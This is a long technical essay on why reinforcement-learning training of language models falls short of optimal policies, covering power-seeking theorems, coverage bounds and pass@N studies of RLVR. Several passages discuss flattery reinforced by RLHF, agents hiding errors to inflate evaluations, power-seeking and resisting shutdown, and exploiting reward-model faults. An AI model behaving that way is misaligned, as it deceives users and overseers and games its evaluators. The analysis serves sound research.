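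Few people dispute that large-scale training runs stop short of an optimal policy, but there is disagreement about why and how much it matters. A run may never sample a better response, or it may sample one and still fail to make it common. Turner's argument about convergence theorems covers only the failure to sample. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, agrees that reinforcement learning probably doesn't produce policies that purely optimise anything. But in his replies to Turner, he denies that gaps in exploration would do much to keep an agent from learning to pursue reward. Such gaps could lead it to pursue the task instead only if the task and the reward coincided perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

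Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, describes a model that can almost always do slightly better by working out which response a human will rate highest. If flattery raises scores a little on most prompts, ordinary training batches will contain many cases where the more flattering response scored higher. Training can then reinforce flattery without first finding a rare response, so a shortage of rollouts gives little protection. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steve Byrnes counters that training doesn't always favour a policy with slightly higher reward. For instance, regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small or simple, may favour a policy that earns slightly less.

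The researcher Daniel Filan expects training to push agents towards reward-optimal behaviour in the situations they know how to reach and handle. On this view, a claim about optimal policies can be roughly right about everyday prompts but almost no help in predicting behaviour in situations that never came up in training.

The shortfall at the end of training may also not be permanent. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that a simple algorithm can train a network that goes on to pursue reward by itself. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which pays. A basic network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and if the payout moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. The same algorithm can also train a network with memory on a game where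 the payout sometimes moves, with the history of its rewards as input. This network can learn to detect the change and switch levers after perhaps five failures, without any change to its weights.

If that happened in a language model, the model could, after training, find rewarding behaviour that it had never sampled during training. Gwern says that whether it happens depends on the richness of the data, the amount of compute and how far training has converged, so finite resources limit this possibility too. A chatbot in ordinary use also doesn't receive a score after each response. It would have to infer from the conversation what a grader would reward, which is harder than counting failed pulls.

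Researchers also choose the algorithms, and they have a reason to replace a method that earns much less reward than is possible. The limits of today's methods are therefore poor evidence about later systems. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must survive many traps before scoring any points. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, could not learn to leave the first room. By 2021, Go-Explore, which stores promising states and returns to them, had solved the game. The game program computes the score exactly, so this evidence is closer to RLVR than to RLHF. With a learned reward model, researchers who choose methods for their high scores may be choosing those that are best at finding the model's errors.

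### Properties that don't need the maximum

The objection also fails for properties of optimal policies that don't disappear when training stops short of the maximum. In the installation example, suppose a partly trained agent hides errors in one attempt out of ten. The evaluator gives it an average value of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always shows errors, and overestimates its results by 0.15 points on average. The agent already meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation. Training that makes hiding more common increases the deception, so a run that stops early still produces some deception, but less of it.

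Turner and Tadepalli generalise an earlier theorem about power-seeking, by which they mean keeping options open and staying alive. The earlier theorem was that, for most reward functions, optimal policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries. Their version doesn't require optimality. Suppose the video game character Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth most in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is worth most in the other four. Swapping values turns each order that favours death into two that favour survival.

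A decision rule that responds to such swaps by changing its choice is called retargetable. If each setting that leads a rule to choose death corresponds to $n$ different settings that lead it to choose survival, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The rule doesn't have to be a good one. The results cover satisficing agents, which accept any outcome that is good enough, and Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better outcomes more often but not always. They even cover a rule that picks an outcome at random, though not one that chooses death whatever the values are.

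Real training can produce something like that stubborn rule, for example through poor exploration. Because DQN never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, changing the value of the treasures elsewhere could not have made it collect them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to have stronger tendencies of this kind. They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a learning algorithm converges to a rule that tends to seek power, the tendency appears after finitely many steps. They don't prove this, and the conjecture sets no limit on the number of steps, which could be as low as a thousand or too high for anyone ever to run.

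The theorem carries over to RLHF only in part. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The optimal RLHF policy has the same form if the reference policy treats all outcomes equally, but pretrained models don't. Suppose the reference policy chooses death 98% of the time and each of two fruits 1% of the time, and the values are 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy still favours survival in four of the six orders. At $\beta = 0.5$, it favours death in all six. The base model's initial probabilities can therefore cancel the tendency towards survival even when there is enough compute to reach the exact optimum.

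Even where the theorem applies, "most" means most of the possible ways of rearranging the reward values, and developers don't choose rewards by rearranging values at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to many theorems of this type. But whatever the theorem implies about real systems, the fact that they are not optimal is not enough reason to dismiss it.

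### What the objection proves about safety

The argument supports the weak conclusion that a theorem about optimal policies does not, by itself, establish anything about a model produced by a finite training run, provided that the property in question could depend on reaching the maximum and nobody has shown that it doesn't. The stronger conclusion, that real models are safe from the behaviour the theorem describes, doesn't follow, because a policy can fail to be optimal in countless ways, and many of them are also bad.

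Wentworth uses evolution as an example of an optimisation process that stopped short. If we treat reproduction as its objective, contraception is a failure of the objective, since contraceptive pills did not exist in the environment where humans evolved and wanting them would not have reduced reproduction there. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted a little reproductive effort. More complete selection would probably have removed it, so Wentworth attributes it to imperfect optimisation. One commenter doubts the biology, suggesting that masturbation might clear out ageing sperm and so improve the expected health of future children. The argument holds even if the commenter is right, because when the optimum is good, stopping short of it causes the problem. Wentworth concludes that an aligned objective, full optimisation and good generalisation would together guarantee an aligned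 model. Finite training prevents full optimisation, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The strong conclusion requires evidence that harmful behaviour is harder for training to find than good behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli give a version of this argument for the agents of 2022, which they considered harmless because those agents could not learn sufficiently complex sequences of actions. Whether this holds depends on the behaviour and the date. Resisting shutdown might take a long plan, but hiding an error takes a few extra characters in a command that the agent was going to run anyway. Lang and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments in which RLHF made language models deceptive when evaluators had limited time or information. Those models came from finite training runs, so they are much better evidence about real training than any theorem.

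Stopping training short of the optimal policy doesn't, in general, favour either optimistic or pessimistic claims about that policy. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. The reference policy admits this once in a million attempts, confidently invents an answer equally often, and otherwise gives a vague reply. The reward model scores admissions and inventions at 1 and vague replies at 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy admits ignorance and invents answers just under half the time each, which gives both optimists and pessimists something to cite. But a training run that samples 10,000 responses to this question has a 98% chance of sampling neither behaviour, and the model would then probably go on giving vague replies.

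Now suppose the reference policy invents an answer once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model's score for admitting ignorance rises to 1.5. The optimal policy admits ignorance about 96% of the time, so the objective favors honesty. But the 10,000 samples will contain about ten invented answers and, 99 times out of 100, no admissions, so training will teach the model to make things up. If the frequencies and scores are swapped, so that admissions are more common and inventions score highest, the same amount of training produces an honest model, even though the optimal policy nearly always invents an answer.

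## How rare a behaviour can be before training misses it

A run that samples 10,000 responses to a question will almost certainly include an answer that the base model gives once in a thousand attempts, but will probably miss one that it gives once in a million. When the base model seldom samples the highest-scoring responses, a problem called poor coverage, training has difficulty finding them, whether or not they are desirable.

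### Two ways to measure coverage

Foster and colleagues measure coverage by the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response to any prompt:

$$C_{\text{ratio}}=\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use the average wait for a best response instead. If the base model gives one of the highest-scoring responses to prompt $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the first one takes $1/p(x)$ samples on average. Averaging over prompts gives

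$$C_{\text{wait}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

With either measure, a larger number means poorer coverage.

In the earlier example with three responses, the base model gave the best one, C, once in a thousand samples, so the average wait for C is 1,000 samples whatever the KL penalty. The ratio depends on the penalty, because the penalty limits how common C becomes under the optimal policy. The ratio is 585 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.3 at $\beta = 0.5$, and it approaches 1,000 as $\beta$ goes to zero. The two measures nearly agree when the penalty is weak and there is a single prompt, but they can differ greatly when there are many prompts, since the ratio depends only on the worst one.

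"Best" here means highest-scoring, so if a reward model gives its top score to flattering falsehoods, good coverage means the base model readily produces them.

The average wait leads directly to a sample count for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. It fails on a prompt only when all $N$ samples miss the best responses, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. This is always less than $1/(pN)$, so averaging over prompts gives

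$$P(\text{failure})\le\frac{C_{\text{wait}}}{N}$$

Drawing $C_{\text{wait}}/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt therefore keeps the failure probability at or below $\varepsilon$.

For a single prompt, the formula gives more samples than necessary. When $p$ is 0.001, it gives 20,000 for a failure rate of 5%, but about 3,000 would do. The extra margin allows for uneven mixtures of prompts. Suppose the base model gives a best response half the time on 99 prompts out of 100, and once in 10,000 attempts on the last one. The average wait for a best response is about 102 samples, nearly all of it due to the hard prompt. A hundred samples per prompt would solve the easy prompts almost every time and the hard one about 1% of the time. Reducing the overall failure rate to 0.5% would take about 6,900 samples per prompt, compared with 20,400 from the formula.

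This guarantee does not apply to PPO and GRPO. Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but PPO and GRPO sample from a policy that changes during training, and its coverage can get worse.

### A floor on the number of samples

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to avoid waiting for lucky samples. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, none can.

In their framework, an algorithm can learn about the model only through a sampling oracle. This imaginary service takes a prompt and a setting of the weights, and returns one response drawn from the resulting policy, along with a list of $d$ numbers, the response's features. A second oracle gives the reward for any response the algorithm submits, and is its only source of information about the reward. Calls to the sampling oracle represent computation, and calls to the reward oracle represent feedback.

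The policies have a simple form, known as linear softmax:

$$\pi_\theta(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle/\beta\big)$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is the list of features, $\theta$ is a list of $d$ adjustable weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Foster and colleagues compare this to training only the last layer of a language model.

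In the informal version of their theorem, the number of samples that any algorithm needs is at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{\,C_{\text{ratio}},\ \exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\,\big\}$$

The formula for the optimal policy implies that the exponential is an upper bound on $C_{\text{ratio}}$, so the coverage is always the smaller of the two. With a maximum reward of 1, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this bound from about 22,000 to about 485 million.

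The formal theorem guarantees less, because its exponent is $1/(2\beta)$. The bound is about 148 samples at $\beta = 0.1$ if there are at least 1,000 features, and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.05$ if there are at least 8,000. It applies even to the fairly undemanding goal of coming within 0.25 of the highest possible objective value three times out of four.

The proof uses a single prompt with many possible responses. The base model nearly always gives a blank answer, which earns no reward. Only one response, chosen at random from the rest, earns a reward of 1, and the base model gives it with a tiny probability. The features of this response point in a random direction, while every other response has features of zero.

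An algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until it draws the valuable response, which takes a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient. It can also guess weights that would make the response more likely, but these help much only if they point close enough to the hidden direction. A guess does so with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2 d/2}$, which is tiny when there are many features. Or it can submit responses to the reward oracle one by one, but it would have to try at least an eighth of all possible responses. Failed attempts all return the same blank answer or the same zero reward, so they hardly narrow the search.

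This shows that some task is that hard for every algorithm, but real tasks usually contain more hints. For example, a nearly correct proof shares steps with a correct one, and a reward model may well score it above nonsense. A task is close to the worst case when only complete success is rewarded and near misses look like any other failure, as in guessing a password. The same argument applies to exploits. A fault in the reward model that only one strange string triggers is as hard to find as a correct answer with the same starting probability.

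### Saving feedback without saving computation

Ordinary online training scores every response it samples, so poor coverage wastes feedback as well as computation. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It saves feedback by requesting scores only when the two responses differ in a way that the pairs already scored do not cover. With $d$ features, responses can differ in only a limited number of ways, so the number of scored pairs stays limited however many pairs the algorithm draws.

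In a second phase, the algorithm fits an estimate of the reward to these scores. It then draws more responses from the base model, keeps some of them, favouring those with high estimated rewards, and uses their true scores to improve the estimate.

The number of scores SpannerSampling needs grows roughly with the square of the number of features and does not depend on coverage, but the number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. If the optimal policy makes some response a million times more likely than the base model does, the algorithm has to generate millions of responses, though a person or a proof checker may need to judge only a small fraction of them. SpannerSampling produces a procedure for filtering the base model's responses, rather than a network with new weights that gives good responses directly. Even after training, each response from the finished policy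 can therefore take about as many base-model samples as the coverage coefficient.

This trade is worthwhile when feedback takes a lot of time or compute, for example when a program needs hours to check a proof. It matters less in the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, where a reward model scores each response with little compute. If people compare responses instead of scoring them, the guarantee gets worse by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. When one response is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

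### Long tasks and feedback along the way

Coverage drops quickly as tasks get longer. If the model takes each step correctly with probability 0.9 and any mistake makes the plan fail, a 100-step plan succeeds about once in 37,600 attempts, and a 200-step plan about once in 1.4 billion.

If a checker judges each step immediately and the model can retry a failed step without restarting the plan, each step takes 1.11 tries on average. The whole plan takes about 111 tries.

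| Chance of getting each step right | Average full attempts at a 100-step plan, with feedback only at the end | Average tries at single steps, with feedback after each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 37,600 | 111 |
| 0.95 | 169 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 101 |

The table also shows how much the base model matters. Raising its chance of getting each step right from 0.90 to 0.99 takes it from almost never completing the task to completing it more than a third of the time.

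Foster and colleagues define a per-step version of their coverage coefficient as the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for the next step to the reference policy's, given the steps so far. For the 100-step plan, this is 1.11 if the optimal policy always takes the right step. Multiplying these ratios across all 100 steps gives the whole-response coefficient of 37,600.

Foster and colleagues also prove that another of their algorithms needs a number of samples that depends on the per-step coefficient instead of the whole-response one. It works backwards from the last step to the first and can resume from any partial response it has already encountered. It needs scores from the reward oracle only for complete responses, not for individual steps. But the proof assumes that the optimal choice at each step depends on known features in the same linear way as before. They call the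 result a proof of concept.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) gives strong evidence that exploration becomes computationally easier when a learner can return to earlier states, though its results concern simplified environments, not language models. Returning is easy with text, since a program can feed the first 40 steps of a solution back into the model and have it continue, but an agent that has sent an email may have no way to undo it.

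How much step-by-step scores help depends on the task. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a branching tree of $H$ reasoning steps with few correct paths. It proves that standard training needs at least about $2^H/H$ samples if it rewards only the final answer, and at most about $H$ if it also rewards correct opening steps. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap can be exponential even in a task with two steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs one in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features if the learner is given only the total reward, but only with the square of the number of features if it is given a separate reward for each step.

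*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* also shows that rewards for final outcomes are enough for efficient learning if a fixed collection of data could cover every situation that the available policies might reach. But when every wrong choice in a long text leads to a new situation, the amount of data needed to cover them all can grow exponentially with the text's length.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, if the data already cover good behaviour well. The 100-step plan is hard because the model so rarely produces such data, so the theorem does not undermine the case for step scores there. The paper also shows how to derive step scores from outcomes, by comparing how often the model succeeds before and after a given step. This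 takes little compute near the end of the plan, since 35% of continuations succeed when ten steps remain. After the first step, only about one continuation in 33,900 succeeds, so the comparison takes as much compute as the original search.

Experiments on automatically checked mathematics suggest that failed attempts often contain useful work. Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the solution. They then sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems from AIME 2025. For eight problems, all 32 solutions failed, but the model reached a right answer from at least one correct opening when it continued from each opening 32 times. This doesn't show that the openings alone made the difference, because each problem could receive up to 1,024 further tries,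 and the model might have solved some of the eight with that many fresh attempts.

Their training method uses a learned grader only to find the first error in a wrong solution, and rewards the steps before it. This gives the algorithm something to learn from even when every sampled solution fails. On several mathematics benchmarks, the method beat training on final answers alone, whether models had one attempt at each problem or several.

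Such results depend on a reliable judge of partial progress. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested scores from another language model, checks of intermediate values, and rules based on the model's uncertainty, but none gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) counts how many points of a reference solution a response reaches, which requires an existing solution.

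Another approach is to begin with shorter tasks. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, a five-step chain succeeds 59% of the time, so training has plenty of successes to reinforce before it moves on to longer tasks. *h1* (2025) reports that a curriculum of short problems joined into longer ones beat standard RLVR, even when each model had 128 attempts at each problem.

In RLHF, a reward model usually scores only the finished response, but it may still score a plan that goes wrong at step 60 higher than one that goes wrong at step 20. If the reward model can tell the two apart, this could provide some of the benefit of step-by-step feedback. The same is true of harmful behaviour. A long deception that is rewarded only once it is complete is as hard to find by chance as an equally unlikely proof, but if each step towards it raises the score a little, training can build it up gradually.

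### The alignment trilemma

In *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that no RLHF system can at once represent a diverse population, withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions, and remain feasible to compute. They call this the alignment trilemma. For a global population, with a representation error below 0.01 and a chance of failure under attack below 0.001, they state that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as $2^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

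The argument assumes that populations and sets of possible attacks grow without limit. The paper does not prove the bound, and its limitations section describes the complexity arguments as sketches that rely on worst-case reasoning and may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. The paper also states that the work has no empirical validation.

The definition of representation requires much less than the bound suggests. A policy counts as representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is close to the average value that people in the population assign to it. If those values lie between 0 and 1, asking about 18,400 randomly chosen people would be enough to estimate the average for a given policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Sahoo and colleagues themselves estimate that true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples,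 which would be expensive to collect but is not an exponential requirement.

The exponential growth therefore has to come from the number of contexts. Fifty yes-or-no facts can describe $2^{50}$ situations, or about $10^{15}$. If people's values in one situation revealed nothing about their values in any other, someone would have to check them all. This is the same kind of worst case as the single hidden response in Foster and colleagues' proof. Real preferences have more structure, and RLHF works only because what a network learns from one prompt carries over to others.

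Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement at between $10^{16}$ and $10^{51}$ operations. A modern AI chip can do $10^{16}$ operations in under a minute, while $10^{51}$ is far beyond any computer. Where the requirement falls in that range depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions, which they do not measure.

An RLHF run only optimises a policy for the reward it is given, and nothing in the trilemma limits which policy it can reach. If the argument is right, the bound applies to a goal that people want but no run optimises for, a model that serves everyone well under all conditions. It gives no reason to expect training to miss harmful behaviour, which requires neither a representative population nor resistance to every attack.

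## Whether reinforcement learning adds behaviours the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning reinforces only the responses a model samples, so the base model may already be able to do everything the trained model can, given enough attempts. Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at the same problems. Almost all of these tests use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

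### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ sampled attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but it has a 63% chance of counting towards pass@100. To estimate pass@$N$ with less noise, researchers usually draw more than $N$ responses and calculate how often a random selection of $N$ would include a correct one. With 3 correct responses out of 1,024, the estimate of pass@256 for that problem is 58%.

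*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues chose this measure because average accuracy can hide an ability that a model shows only occasionally. They preferred it to best-of-N sampling because a selection method can pick a wrong answer when a correct one is available.

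Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@N at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.01%. Pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to about 45%, but pass@1,024 has fallen from nearly 100% to about 55%, because the trained model has only about a 10% chance of solving the second problem in 1,024 attempts.

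A score of zero doesn't prove that the base model can't produce a behaviour. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that any finite number of samples will miss possible responses if they are rare enough. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that if 1,024 attempts at a problem all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%. Training also draws many more samples than the test, and their runs drew 8,192 responses per step. If a useful trick appeared in one response in a thousand, 1,024 test samples would miss it about 36% of the time, while each training step would produce it about eight times.

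A success can also be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these. Six were clear cases, and five of the six had at least one response with correct reasoning. The trained model had solved six, four of them with correct reasoning. Guessing accounts for some of the successes at large $N$, but not for most of those they checked.

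### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

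In one 450-step run of Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of that fall came after step 150, when pass@256 was still 68.3%. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same problems, models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256. The drop in pass@256 is therefore modest and depends on the method and length of training.

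Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the bounds of what current RLVR can do, but training also fell well short of those bounds. Every algorithm's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained models still did not reliably solve most of the problems that the base model could occasionally solve. In contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@$N$ than its base model at every $N$ they tested. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but they leave open whether much larger runs would change the result for RLVR.

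A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They reported that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that its base model failed even with extensive sampling. Their companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes the training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already produced long chains of reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, over eight consecutive runs totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours. From time to time they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model. Each replacement relaxes the KL penalty's limit on rare responses, because that limit is relative to the current reference policy.

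The companion report gives gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and the checker rejected them. The reward also gave partial credit for programming and puzzles, for example by scoring a program on the share of tests it passed. Training length was therefore not the only difference between ProRL and the runs that Yue and colleagues examined.

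Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, later retested its models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on most tasks. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed 175 that the base model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the first version of the trained model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

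Longer training sometimes extended coverage but more often reduced it. Wu and colleagues caution that a checker's occasional mistakes matter more as $N$ grows, because one wrongly accepted answer among thousands is enough to count a question as solved.

### Changing the starting probability

These comparisons can't show how the results would change if the base model were more or less likely to succeed. Clay and colleagues varied that probability directly, using the film-quotation task described earlier. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were the target quotation, and trained another copy to avoid it. They then ran reinforcement learning with the sparse reward on both copies and on the unmodified model.

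| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Fine-tuned on the quotation: before | Fine-tuned on the quotation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

All four copies that had learned to avoid the quotation started at 0% and stayed there. Different models vary in size and family as well as starting probability, but each row compares versions of the same network. Qwen3-8B went from complete failure to complete success after fine-tuning made the quotation common.

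Clay and colleagues treat the Qwen3-1.7B run as a failure, but it made the quotation about twenty times as common, so a longer run might have succeeded. The measured zeros also don't rule out rare successes, since finding none in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

With the dense edit-distance reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0%. On this task, partial credit helped the models that already produced the quotation occasionally but not the one that never did.

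The second task, a problem from AIME 2025, was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. One factor gives 67 pairs and the other gives 51, but both include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. Clay and colleagues wrote a reward for this one problem. Another language model judged whether a response had reached five milestones, from setting up the factors to subtracting the duplicate pair, and later milestones earned more credit. An answer of 118, which counts $(0,0)$ twice, earned 0.6 points, and 117 earned the full point.

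Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.92% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with the dense reward. Each figure comes from 128 samples, so the gain from the sparse reward is about eight correct answers. The gain from the dense reward is far too large to be noise.

This result is weaker support than it seems for Clay and colleagues' conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviour the base model almost never produces. At a success rate of 3.92% per attempt, the base model had a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by the pass@N test it already had this ability. They report that training led the model to combine partial steps into valid solutions unlike the worked solution used for fine-tuning, but those solutions could still resemble ones the base model sometimes found. They also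 knew the answer when they built the reward, and they tested the model on the same problem.

The copy that had learned to avoid the correct answer never produced it, even with the dense reward. Its average reward still rose to about 0.6, the reward for answering 118 or for reaching all five milestones without giving the right number. Partial credit apparently led this model to a nearly correct solution but no further.

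In a separate experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards, given regardless of whether an answer was right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved at mathematics when trained on a narrow set of mathematics prompts. OLMo 3, trained in a similar way, fell from 86% to about 32% on school-level word problems. They explain that random rewards mostly reinforce the answers a model already produces most often, which helps only if those answers are usually right. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything new.

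### Coverage that rises on some tasks and falls on others

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared the trained model with the original on six benchmarks, using 1,024 attempts per question.

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1,024 before | pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
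| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose on every benchmark, while coverage fell on three and rose on three. Some of these changes in coverage mean little. GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so a random guesser would solve 99% of them within 16 attempts. The drop there probably means the trained model repeats the same wrong choice more consistently, not that it has lost scientific knowledge. The two AIME results each depend on two questions out of 30, and three of those four questions switched between solved and unsolved because of one to three correct responses.

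The results on BoxNet, a puzzle in which the model must plan moves that carry coloured boxes to their targets, are more convincing. Coverage rose by 17 questions out of 100. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the training data, coverage rose to 67%. They also trained a Google model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the mathematics problems, and its BoxNet coverage rose from 16% to 30% even though its accuracy on a single attempt fell. The base version of Gemma failed one BoxNet question in all 1,024 attempts, and the trained version solved it in 749.

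Performance could also fall just as abruptly. The base Qwen model solved a particular programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training that included programming problems, all 1,024 of its programs for that problem exceeded the time limit.

To compare how the models solved problems, Cheng and colleagues then took 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. They used another language model to group the responses by solution route, meaning the main idea behind a solution, regardless of notation or arithmetic. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) followed a route absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base responses compared every pair of matching positions, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, a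 much faster method.

Sixteen samples from the base model are too few to show that a route is new. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 samples will contain it, and a fresh set of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first set. The 12.7% therefore includes some routes that the base model already used. In the binary-search example, the base model could have used the method in up to about 17% of its responses, so the rise to 69% shows that training made the method much more common, but not that training introduced it.

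Cheng and colleagues show that such changes in preference are enough to raise or lower coverage. The outcome depends mainly on problems that the base model solves about once in $N$ attempts. Coverage grows if training favours the strategy that such a problem needs, and shrinks if training favours a competing strategy.

### Selection, recombination or new behaviour

There are three ways to read these results. On the selection reading, training only makes some of the base model's existing responses more common. On the recombination reading, it joins steps the base model can already perform into procedures that the base model practically never completes. The most far-reaching reading is that training creates behaviour whose parts the base model also lacked.

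No response starts at exactly zero probability, so any trained policy is a reweighting of the base model's responses, and the selection reading is always true in its strictest form. It becomes testable only if "existing" responses are those the base model produces within some realistic number of attempts. In that form, it fits the graph-colouring result well and describes much of what Yue and colleagues found. It is harder to reconcile with the BoxNet question that went from 0 to 749 successes, although a base success rate of 0.2% could have gone undetected.

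The best evidence for recombination comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled everything the model had learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a grammar of rewriting rules over 20 symbols and trained a small network from scratch to apply one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeds that limit, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go straight from "bae" to "a".

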